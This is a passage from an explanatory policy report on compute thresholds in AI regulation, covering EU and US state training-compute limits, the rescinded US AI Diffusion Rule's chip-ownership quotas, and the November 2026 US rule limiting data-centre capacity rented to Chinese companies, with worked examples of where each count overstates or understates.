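The order's two thresholds would have covered different developers. At 16 bits, a cluster needed about 101,000 H100s to exceed 10²⁰ FLOP/s. According to Erben and colleagues, the AI company xAI was the first to build a cluster of 100,000, in Memphis in July 2024. That cluster would have been just below the threshold at 16 bits and far above it at 8 bits. At 40% utilisation, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. The 20,000 chips in the example could do the same in five months, and two clusters of 60,000 chips at separate sites could do it together in less than a month. At 16 bits, none of these clusters would have triggered the cluster duty, but the training threshold would have applied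 in all three cases.

### Why regulators count training compute

Regulators use training compute because it roughly predicts what a model can do. As developers increase compute, data and parameters together, a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly, a pattern known as a scaling law. Practical abilities also improve, but less predictably. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo and colleagues, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3. Early versions could hardly do arithmetic, and the ability appeared suddenly at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

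Pistillo and colleagues also argue that training compute is an objective measure that developers can estimate before training and outsiders can verify afterwards. Large training runs cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler add that the measure is hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute to stay below a threshold will generally get a weaker model.

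A fixed threshold covers more models over time, though, because the compute used for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. A developer whose largest model is at a tenth of the threshold can expect to reach it in less than two years. Erben and colleagues thought the EU's threshold would soon cover too many models for regulators to examine, and recommended raising it to 10²⁶ operations.

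Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that improvements in algorithms have had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. If that continued for three years, developers could match a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train using only about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU's threshold.

Lawmakers have planned for revisions. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament, and from January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

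### Capability that the count misses

Developers can also make a model more capable by using more compute when they run it. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering and does better on many tasks the longer it works. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

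Erben and colleagues reply that this computing usually takes place after release, when customers use the model, so a threshold for developers should not cover it. They would count it if the developer used it during training. This is reasonable for deciding which models to test, but a training count cannot distinguish a company with enough chips to run a thousand copies of a model from one with enough to run a million. A count of the compute a company controls can show this difference because it includes the chips that run models as well as those that train them.

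Developers can also gain capability by building on existing models. Suppose a developer trains a parent model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and distils it into a smaller model with another 5 × 10²⁴. The smaller model may have much of the parent's ability, but it is below the EU's threshold because the parent's training doesn't count towards its total. The Commission can still designate the smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds. The developer also can't count on avoiding the rules for the parent by keeping it private, since the Act may cover models that a company never releases (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

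California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing that the developer itself has used or intends to use. A company that downloads another firm's model and fine-tunes it with 10²⁴ operations therefore probably falls outside the definition, even if the original training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

How much later training to count was disputed even before these methods spread. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, noting that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and that developers repeat it too often for constant re-measurement to be practical. But they also cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can help as much as multiplying training compute by five to twenty. By 2025 later training took a larger share of the total, about 20% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, according to Erben and colleagues. The EU, California and New York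 all include it. This makes the count more complete, but a small amount of well-chosen training can still add ability far out of proportion to its share of the operations.

Splitting a training run across several sites doesn't reduce the developer's total, because the law adds up the operations wherever they take place, but it does make a false total harder to detect. If the developer in the example rented 2,500 chips from each of eight cloud companies, each company would supply 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold. As with the banks that dealt with Archegos, no supplier's records would show the whole amount.

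### Regulating the developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models. In their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and a law could count only spending on compute.

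Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute will become harder to define. They ask whether repeated work should count twice if a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and whether all of the computing counts as training if a model keeps learning while customers use it. Different states might give different answers, and companies could exploit the differences. The Commission published its guidelines eleven days after the paper and settled some of the questions they had raised, such as how to treat synthetic data. The California and New York laws do not mention synthetic data.

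They also argue that some dangers come from the company rather than from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. A law that applies to the whole company can address all of these risks, and legislators would have to update it less often because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

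One objection is that a developer could divide its spending among subsidiaries to keep each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example in banking, and that the split would be obvious with so few leading developers. They partly accept another objection, that the law would not cover smaller companies if dangerous capabilities became cheap. In that case, they say, entity-based regulation would still be necessary for the leading developers but might not be enough.

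Spending is also hard to measure. Erben and colleagues considered thresholds based on the cost of training a model and found no standard way to decide whether to include staff and experiments. A test based on research spending would have the same problem, and it could also make ownership matter again. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, renting 20,000 H100s for 90 days costs $108 million. A developer that bought its chips two years earlier might report a much smaller expense for the same run. Legislators could avoid this discrepancy by valuing all computing at the market rent, as SB 1047 would have done.

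California and New York have in effect chosen a mixture. The heavier duties apply only to developers that pass both a compute threshold for one model and a revenue threshold for the whole company. Some of those duties, such as planning for the risks of using models internally, concern how the company operates. Ball and Ramakrishnan considered such mixtures a sensible intermediate step. A company that never trains a model above 10²⁶ operations is still exempt, however much computing it controls.

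### What capacity shows earlier

A developer usually knows how many chips it will have long before it knows how many operations a model will take. Erben and colleagues estimate that it can tell how much compute will be available three to twelve months before training, when it plans its infrastructure. It settles on a design one to three months before training and commits chips to the main run in the last two weeks. It knows the exact number of operations only when the run ends, typically two to six months after it began.

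The EU tries to get the information as early as a count of operations allows. Developers should estimate the total before pre-training starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, they have to keep monitoring in case they train for longer than planned. Even so, a developer that signed a lease for 20,000 chips in January and began training in September might not have to tell the Commission until September. A regulator counting controlled compute would learn about the chips as soon as the developer gained control of them, and one that also required reports of reserved capacity could learn about them in January.

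The earlier warning is less precise, because the developer might use its 20,000 chips to train ten models with 6 × 10²⁴ operations each, none of which would pass the EU's threshold, or only to run models it had already trained. A capacity threshold can also miss developers that take longer to train a model. In a year, 5,000 H100s can perform about as many operations as 20,000 can in 90 days, so a developer with 5,000 could train the same model while staying below a threshold of 10,000 chips.

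## The AI Diffusion Rule, 2025: limits on chips owned and installed

Training thresholds apply to developers based on how they use their chips. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the US government tried instead to control where chips went. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, capped the combined total processing performance (TPP) of the chips that countries could receive and companies could own abroad. The government never enforced the rule, but it remains the clearest example of a compute threshold based on ownership.

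The rule required a licence to export advanced data-centre chips to any country. Companies based in 18 partner countries, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, were largely exempt if they kept the chips in those countries. Applicants from Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could expect a refusal. The rule set quotas for all other countries, including India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that developers need large clusters to train the most advanced models, so the United States could influence who trained these models by controlling where companies built the clusters.

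### Quotas for countries and companies

Each country outside the partner list had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. The quota could double if the country's government gave the United States security assurances. The Bureau planned to add up the TPP of the chips it licensed for the country from 2025 on, and to subtract the TPP of chips that broke or left the country. Applicants had to submit a purchase order or an equally firm contract, so an option to buy more chips would not have used any of the quota.

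A company could also receive a smaller amount, 26.9 million TPP or about 1,700 H100s, each year without a licence. This allowance belonged to the "ultimate parent entity" that owned the chips, so a group could not multiply it by buying through several subsidiaries. Purchases from all suppliers counted towards the same allowance. The buyer had to certify to each supplier that it was still within the limit, and the supplier had to send the certificate to the Bureau. The banks that dealt with Archegos had no such central record to check what it told them against.

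Companies that wanted more chips could apply to become "validated end users", which gave them easier access if they accepted security rules and inspections. A national authorisation covered one company in one country. Its limit rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. The Bureau chose these figures to keep each company's clusters about 12 months behind the size the Bureau expected the most advanced models to require.

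| Limit outside the partner countries | Whose chips count towards it | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly allowance without a licence | One owner, including its whole corporate group | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country quota, 2025–27 | All buyers licensed in the country | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country quota with government assurances | All buyers licensed in the country | Up to 1,580 million | 99,800 |
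| National authorisation, first quarter of 2025 | One approved company in one country | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National authorisation, 2027 | One approved company in one country | 5,064 million | 319,900 |

Chips under a national authorisation did not count towards the country's quota, and several approved companies could operate in the same country.

### The 25% test

Companies based in the United States or a partner country could apply for a universal authorisation, which let them build data centres almost anywhere without a separate approval for each country. In return, they could place no more than 25% of their computing power outside the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. US companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

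The rule measured a company's computing power as the total TPP of the advanced chips "owned by the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities", so chips leased from others did not count.

Suppose a French cloud company owns 100,000 H100s and has installed 20,000 of them outside the partner countries. It also leases another 50,000 H100s abroad. Because the chips all have the same TPP rating, any percentage of the chips is the same percentage of their total TPP.

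| What counts | Chips outside the partner countries | Total chips | Share outside | Within the 25% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned chips only, as in the rule | 20,000 | 100,000 | 20% | Yes |
| Owned and leased chips, with the leased chips outside the partner countries | 70,000 | 150,000 | 46.7% | No |
| Owned and leased chips, with the leased chips in partner countries | 20,000 | 150,000 | 13.3% | Yes |

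The company passes the rule's test even if it controls 70,000 chips outside the partner countries, nearly half its total. If leased chips counted, it would still fail after bringing all its own chips home, because the 50,000 leased chips alone would be a third of the total.

Counting leased chips can also loosen a percentage limit. In the third case, it would let the company install 37,500 chips outside the partner countries instead of 25,000, just because it had rented more chips inside them. An ownership test has a similar weakness when a company leases chips out. If the French company let other firms use 40,000 of its chips in France, those chips would still raise the number it could install elsewhere. A fixed limit in TPP avoids both problems.

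The 7% limit creates a similar gap between ownership and control. The company could install only 7,000 of its own chips in any one country outside the partner list, so it would have to spread its 20,000 across at least three. But it could lease all 50,000 of the other chips in a single country.

The leased chips would still have counted towards their owners' limits. At 791.6 million TPP, they slightly exceed the ordinary quota for a whole country, so a single owner would probably have needed a national authorisation to hold them all in one place. The rule therefore limited how many chips owners could lease out, but did not count those chips towards the French company's 25% limit. A company close to that limit could have sold some of the chips it held abroad to a local firm and rented them back, provided the buyer had permission to own them.

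### What customers could rent

The rule also restricted infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which a customer rents computing power and runs its own software on it. The restriction depended on what the customer trained, regardless of how many chips it rented.

Validated end users needed the Bureau's permission to provide IaaS for training the most advanced models if the customer was based outside the United States and the partner countries. Companies in partner countries that received chips without a licence had to accept a similar condition. It applied to models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train and whose developers kept the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) private. The rule exempted models no more capable than the best one with public weights.

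Customers could rent chips to run existing models without this restriction. They could also use advanced models through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send requests without receiving the weights. Under the conditions for validated end users, the government would prohibit these services only if it placed equivalent restrictions on data centres in the United States.

For example, an Indian developer could have rented 20,000 H100s from a validated cloud company in Germany for the previous section's 90-day training run, which stays below 10²⁶ operations. If the run had continued past day 146, the cloud company would have needed permission, even though the developer would have controlled the same number of chips throughout.

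The rule prohibited validated end users from carrying out even part of such a training run without permission. But if a developer had divided the work among several cloud companies, each would have had to rely on the developer to tell it the total.

The rule considered both a customer's own location and its ultimate parent's headquarters when deciding where the customer was based. A cloud company in a partner country would have had to treat a Dublin subsidiary of a Singaporean group as Singaporean, even though Ireland was on the partner list. The Bureau justified this by citing public reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in other countries to buy controlled chips.

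The same test applied less strictly to renting within the United States. If the US subsidiary of a Brazilian company, for example, wanted to train one of these models in an American data centre, the cloud company was supposed to treat this as a "red flag", because the subsidiary might send the weights to its parent. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the subsidiary planned to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the subsidiary that it needed one.

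A headquarters test also relies on ownership, but of the customer rather than the chips. A regulator can learn more from it about who will benefit from rented computing. The test predates the Diffusion Rule and outlasted it. In May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that a 2023 licence requirement still applied to chips for subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever the subsidiaries operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

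### Where ownership was the right thing to count

The quotas divided up a limited supply of chips, and ownership and location suit that task better than control does. The Bureau could count each chip against one quota when it granted the licence and ignore later changes in who rented it.

Ownership also made sense for security, because an owner can usually secure a building or require its operator to do so, while a customer that connects over the internet generally cannot. Validated end users needed guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time, and their server rooms could not have windows. They also had to protect chips in transit, detect tampering and dispose of old chips safely.

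The Bureau of Industry and Security recognised that one company might own the chips while others owned the building, guarded it and ran the computers. It made the owner of the chips responsible for the application. If the owner could not vouch for everything itself, it had to name the other companies involved and obtain written assurances from them. Any other company that operated the chips needed its own authorisation.

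Validated end users had to report twice a year how many chips they had at each site. Applicants for a national authorisation also had to explain how they would show that chips had not left the country. One method suggested in the rule was to measure how long signals took to travel between the chips and a secure server nearby. A long delay could indicate that someone had moved the chips.

These measures all concern the hardware, and the Bureau was worried about theft and smuggling. Who rents the chips matters little for preventing either. A cloud company can cut off a customer, but the US government may never recover a chip smuggled into another country.

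### Where ownership missed the user

A country's quota limited how many chips it could receive but did not determine how much computing its companies could use. A foreign developer could have rented all 49,900 H100s in a country that had filled its quota, leaving none for local companies. Local companies could also have rented far more than that in the United States, as long as they did not train the most advanced models. The Bureau intended to allow such rentals from the United States, since it wanted companies around the world to keep their access to AI without having the largest clusters in their own countries.

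The limits on companies had a more serious gap. In 2027, three approved companies in one country could each have owned about 320,000 H100s and rented them all to one customer. That customer would have controlled about 960,000 chips, even though the Bureau had set the limit to keep each owner's clusters a year behind the leading ones. The customer would have needed permission to train the most advanced models on these chips, but it could have run models on all of them without it.

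The Bureau might not have noticed. Companies with a national authorisation had to send it a list of their customers every six months, so it could have seen that all three served the same customer. But the list did not have to show how much computing each customer rented. Requiring that figure would have let the Bureau calculate each customer's total without changing the quotas for owners.

The smaller yearly allowance had a similar gap. Ten unrelated owners could have bought 1,700 H100s each and rented them to one developer, which would have controlled 17,000. The certificate these owners would have signed did not specifically restrict IaaS, although the guidance on red flags would still have applied if they knew the developer was training one of the most advanced models.

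The rule made one exception for chips that a different company was going to operate. An owner based in the United States or a partner country could count them against the operator's yearly allowance instead of its own. This was optional, so owners would presumably have done it when their own allowance was running out. Like the optional adjustments in the SEC's rule 18f-4, it gave companies a way to reduce their own count.

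### Objections and rescission

Nvidia and other companies opposed the rule as soon as the government announced it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* reports that critics argued the restrictions were too broad and would weaken the US industry's global position. They feared that foreign competitors would sell to the customers American companies could not supply, and would eventually catch up with American technology. US allies and partners also protested.

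Supercomputer controls lost much of their effect once buyers could get similar machines elsewhere, which gives this objection some weight. Whether the same would have happened with AI chips depends on how many comparable chips other suppliers could have made. The critics would have had the same objection to a quota based on controlled compute, because they were concerned about lost sales regardless of which company the chips counted towards.

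The Trump administration made a different complaint. The Bureau called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would hold back American innovation, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule was complicated. A US cloud company with a universal authorisation had to stay within the 25%, 7% and 50% limits, meet the security requirements and give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data centre. But counting owned chips was one of the simpler parts, and most of the complexity came from treating countries and companies differently and from trying to control model weights as well as chips.

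On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, told the Bureau not to enforce it in the meantime (Reed Smith, *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

The rule nevertheless remained in the regulations for another 18 months. In February 2026 the Bureau sent the White House a final rule apparently meant to remove parts of it, but withdrew the draft in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked GAO whether the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule that the Bureau should have submitted to Congress. GAO decided that the instruction not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was a rule that had to be submitted, but that the planned rescission was not yet one, the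 law firm Pillsbury reports.

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also limits how much computing foreign data centres may provide to Chinese companies. The new rule removed the quotas, the 25% test and the controls on model weights. Morrison Foerster note that it kept an exemption for companies that develop, make or store chips, and the worldwide reach of US controls over chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

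## The US remote access rule, November 2026: a limit on rented capacity

The document that removed the Diffusion Rule from the regulations replaced that rule's count of owned chips with a count of rented ones. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a US licence to equip a foreign data centre that it knows will provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, even though those companies will own none of the chips. The government wrote the new rule to close a gap left by limits on ownership.

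### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

US export controls apply when someone sends an item, such as a chip or software, to another country. In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to these controls. The customer sends in data and gets back results, but never receives the computer. The Bureau reaffirmed this position in 2014 (Wiley, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*). Similarly, it did not count letting foreigners use a program on a US server as an export, as long as they could not download the program and did not receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology.

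The opinion came more than 13 years before the first US controls on AI chips, and it weakened them considerably. From 2023, suppliers needed a licence to send advanced chips to a subsidiary of a Chinese company anywhere in the world. But a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy the chips and rent them to that subsidiary, or to its parent in Beijing. The controls depended on who received the chips and where, so they did not apply to a company that rented them.

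Chinese companies can buy some advanced chips if their suppliers get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of applications to send them H100s, but Nvidia's newer B200 is too fast to qualify. Renting abroad therefore mattered most to companies that wanted the newest chips or whose suppliers could not get a licence for older ones.

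### How much they rented

There are few public figures on the size of these rentals. In August 2026, a US agency was still mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had drawn attention to the practice.

Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that, shortly before the government acted, Nvidia began requiring overseas cloud partners to reserve 51% of their capacity for customers from outside China. Under that quota, a partner with 100,000 H100s could still have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, with a combined TPP of about 776 million, or 65 times the threshold in the November rule. For a small partner, the quota was stricter than the rule. A partner with 1,000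 H100s could have rented 490 of them to Chinese companies under the quota, compared with 757 under the rule.

Chinese companies also tried to secure capacity before the rule arrived. On 12 November, Reuters reported that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving computing capacity overseas and that other companies had contacted data-centre operators. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that the story relied on three unnamed people. Reserving early would not have helped much, because the rule has no permanent exemption for existing customers.

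Some coverage of the rule cites a larger figure. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is equivalent to roughly a million H100s, if each needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling. The estimate covers chips physically moved to China, so it doesn't measure how many chips Chinese companies rent elsewhere.

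*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes trade statistics that form part of the evidence for the estimate. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. The two governments record trade differently. If a server made in Taiwan reaches China through Malaysia, China records it as an import from Taiwan, while Taiwan records it as an export to Malaysia. The statistics also include ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China. But the equipment arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia costs an average of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, so Nanos and colleagues conclude that much of it must contain AI chips. A limit on renting does not restrict shipments of these chips, which were already illegal to send to China without a licence.

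### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026, the House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote access to US technology much as it controls exports. The bill then needed the Senate's approval, and it had not become law by early December, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among pending measures.

The November rule achieves part of the same result under existing law. The Bureau still controls the shipment or transfer of chips, but has added a condition about who will use them afterwards. This is less direct than treating remote access as an export, which is how some news coverage describes the rule. Wiley therefore concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the 2009 opinion but does not entirely overturn it.

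This limits the rule's reach, because a chip that never leaves the United States is not exported. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Act could give the government clearer authority over such access. A statute would also be harder for a later administration to reverse than a regulation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its 132-page rule as an "interim final rule", which took effect before the public could comment. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. According to the Bureau's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau to issue it. The rule calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, throughout because an executive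 order requires agencies to use that term.

### How section 744.24 works

A new section of the export regulations, 744.24, sets the limit on renting. Suppose a Japanese company orders 2,000 H100s for a new data centre and plans to rent 800 of them to the Tokyo subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer. Whether the supplier needs a licence depends on the chips, the customer, the amount of computing and what the supplier knows.

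The section covers advanced AI chips and computers that contain them. Export rules often exempt foreign products when US parts make up only a small share of their value, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here. A server built in Taiwan around American chips is therefore covered.

The customer counts as Chinese because its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, which under the rule includes Hong Kong. The same test applies to Macau and to the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo. The rule covers direct and indirect access, so the result would be the same if the Japanese company rented the chips to a reseller that passed them on to the subsidiary.

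The 800 chips have a combined TPP of 12.7 million, which exceeds the threshold of 12 million. The supplier therefore needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of the plan. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by ignoring obvious signs. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects suppliers and data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

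The Bureau reviews applications case by case, so crossing the threshold does not mean automatic refusal. The review may cover more than the rented chips, because the licence requirement applies to chips destined for a data centre that will provide the computing to Chinese companies. Read literally, that includes all 2,000 chips in the order, even though other customers will use 1,200 of them.

The table applies the rule to different versions of this plan.

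| Capacity provided to the Chinese-owned customer | Combined TPP | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s at one site | 11.1 million | No |
| 800 H100s at one site | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 500 H100s at each of two linked sites | 15.8 million | Yes |
| 700 H100s at one site, rising to 800 a year later | 11.1 million, then 12.7 million | Yes, for the increase |
| 800 H100s at one site, used only to recommend products to online shoppers | 12.7 million | No |

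The third row depends on the test for linked data centres. Morrison Foerster describe these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The Bureau thus counts capacity across sites that work together, whereas the 1990s supercomputer controls rated each machine alone. An ordinary internet connection between two buildings would presumably not be enough, but the description does not give a minimum speed. Sites might count as linked if their operator moves customers' work between them to keep them all busy, even if no customer uses two at once.

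The fourth row shows how the rule applies after the chips have arrived. Under US export law, a new use or user within the same foreign country can count as a transfer, even if the chips stay where they are. Whoever makes the change, such as the chips' owner or the data centre's operator, must then get a licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase. Without this provision, a data centre could buy chips to serve local customers and switch to Chinese customers a month later. An operator must therefore keep checking its customers for as long as it has the chips, including whether a Chinese company has bought any of those customers.

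The last row reflects an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a shop or social media company shows its users. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". The exception is the only part of the test that depends on what the chips do, and it is hard to check from outside because chips that rank videos can usually train a language model too. If the customer switched them to training one, the exception would no longer apply and the operator would need a licence.

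Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", which could prevent them from buying more chips. Suppliers have until 21 December to deliver chips that were already on their way when the rule took effect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

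The same document created a second licence requirement, unrelated to renting. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the government considers smuggling from these countries unusually likely. Companies with a US parent are exempt if the supplier files reports. The government will therefore review most large shipments to these five countries, whoever the customers are, and the 12,000,000 threshold will matter there mainly for US-owned data centres and for later changes of customer.

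### Whether several customers count together

Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at the same data centre. Together they rent 1,000 chips with 15.8 million TPP, but each company's share is about 1.6 million. The data centre exceeds the threshold only if the rule adds the ten rentals together.

The rule's introduction supports either reading. It refers in one place to computing provided to "an entity" headquartered in the listed countries, and in another to computing provided to "companies". The threshold applies to "aggregate" TPP, which could mean the total for all the chips one customer uses or the total for all such customers. Morrison Foerster advise operators to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest, which suggests that they expect the Bureau to assess those customers as a group. They also identify the threshold and how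 capacity is added up as key subjects for public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

The better reading depends on the rule's purpose. Ten companies that compete with each other are unlikely to train one model together, so adding their chips together overstates what any of them could do. But if the threshold applies to each customer separately, a data centre could devote its whole capacity to Chinese companies without a licence, as long as each stayed below it. The Bureau could address both problems by adding up the chips used by all companies under one ultimate parent, and combining unrelated customers' totals only if those customers share a project.

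The rule is also harder to apply to operators that sell computing on demand. A customer might be allowed up to 1,000 H100s but normally use 200, and the particular chips may change from hour to hour. The rule refers to computing that the data centre "will provide", which fits a fixed lease better than a shared pool. If the permitted maximum counts, the customer exceeds the threshold even if it never uses more than 200 chips. If only actual use counts, a busy weekend could create a licence requirement that the operator did not foresee. An operator could avoid this uncertainty by setting a firm ceiling in its contract and software.

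### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the threshold as a level of computing that companies could use to train or run advanced models. That explains why there is a threshold, but not why it is 12 million TPP instead of, say, 5 million or 50 million.

It takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold, but far fewer of Nvidia's newer chips. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 are enough. The Blackwell Ultra chips in Nvidia's GB300 systems are rated at about 60,000, so 201 are enough. Nvidia sells these in racks of 72, so a third rack would take a customer over the threshold.

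TPP ratings exaggerate how much better the newest chips are for training. TPP uses whichever bit length gives the highest result, which for the GB300 is 4 bits. The GB300 is about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, but developers use 4-bit numbers mainly to run models they have already trained. A group of 201 GB300s has the same total TPP as 758 H100s but only about two-thirds of their combined speed at 16 bits.

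For H100s working with 16-bit numbers, the threshold corresponds to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. In a year of training at 40% utilisation, they would perform:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 31,536,000 × 0.4 ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. At the same pace, a run of 10²⁶ would take more than ten years. With 8-bit numbers, the chips could run twice as fast and would pass the EU's threshold in a little over six months. A Chinese company limited to one data centre just below the US rule's threshold could therefore train a useful model, but could not keep up with developers that use tens of thousands of chips.

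The threshold looks less restrictive for running models than for training them. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. If a model uses 50 billion parameters per token and the chips run at 20% utilisation, they would process about 1.5 million tokens a second, enough for 30,000 copies working at 50 tokens a second each. The rule's introduction lists coordinated cyber-espionage among the Bureau's concerns, and there the number of copies may matter as much as the size of the largest model a company could train.

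The figure is also low compared with the Diffusion Rule, which would have let a company in most countries acquire 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. But that allowance did not apply to Chinese companies, and a government has reason to set a lower threshold for customers whose access it wants to restrict.

### Where the count overstates

The rule counts 1,000 H100s the same whether a Chinese drug company rents them to screen molecules or an AI developer rents them to train a language model. The only exception for harmless work is for recommender systems. Idle chips also count in full, so if the drug company reserves its chips for the whole year but uses them for half of it, its TPP does not change.

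TPP also doesn't measure how long a customer rents the chips. A company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for five years stays below it, although the second company could perform roughly 800 times as many operations.

Case-by-case review could correct these errors. A data centre could show the Bureau that its customer was screening molecules, or needed the chips for only two days, and the Bureau could grant a licence. An overstated count therefore does less harm here than in a fixed cap. But getting a licence takes time and money, and a customer that needs chips for a weekend will not wait weeks for permission, so the review may have the same effect as a ban on short rentals.

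The Bureau could reduce the problem by exempting rentals that are too small in total to matter. It might, for example, exempt a customer that rents for less than a month and has no other rental that year. The operator could apply this test using its existing billing records.

### Where the count understates

Section 744.24 limits the capacity each data centre provides rather than the total a customer rents. If a Chinese company rents capacity at several unlinked sites, each below the threshold, no site needs a licence, however large the total. Like Archegos's banks, the operators may not know about one another. The Bureau may not know either, because operators below the threshold do not have to apply for a licence.

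This omission makes the rule better suited to limiting training than to limiting how many copies of a model a company can run. To train a large model across several sites, a developer needs connections good enough for the chips to exchange results constantly. Sites connected that closely are likely to meet the test for linked data centres, so the rule would count them together. But copies of a finished model can run at different sites without communicating.

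According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to respond to the rule by training models in China and running them overseas. The rule covers computing used to run models, so a company that put all of that computing in one foreign data centre could still exceed the threshold. If the company spread it across unconnected sites to be near its customers, as many internet services do, it might not exceed the threshold at any of them.

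The headquarters test can also understate a company's access. It works well for a subsidiary with a clear Chinese parent, but less well for a company that several investors own jointly, or one that has moved its headquarters while most of its staff remain in China. The duty to investigate ownership and control is broader than the licence requirement, so a supplier might find that a customer has close ties to China but that no licence is necessary.

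Adding up each customer's capacity across operators would close the largest of these gaps. The Bureau would need reports from data centres well below 12,000,000 TPP, since a customer's total could be made up of small rentals. It would also have to match subsidiaries and resellers to their parents, and foreign cloud companies might object to giving the US government their customer lists.

### Objections and replies

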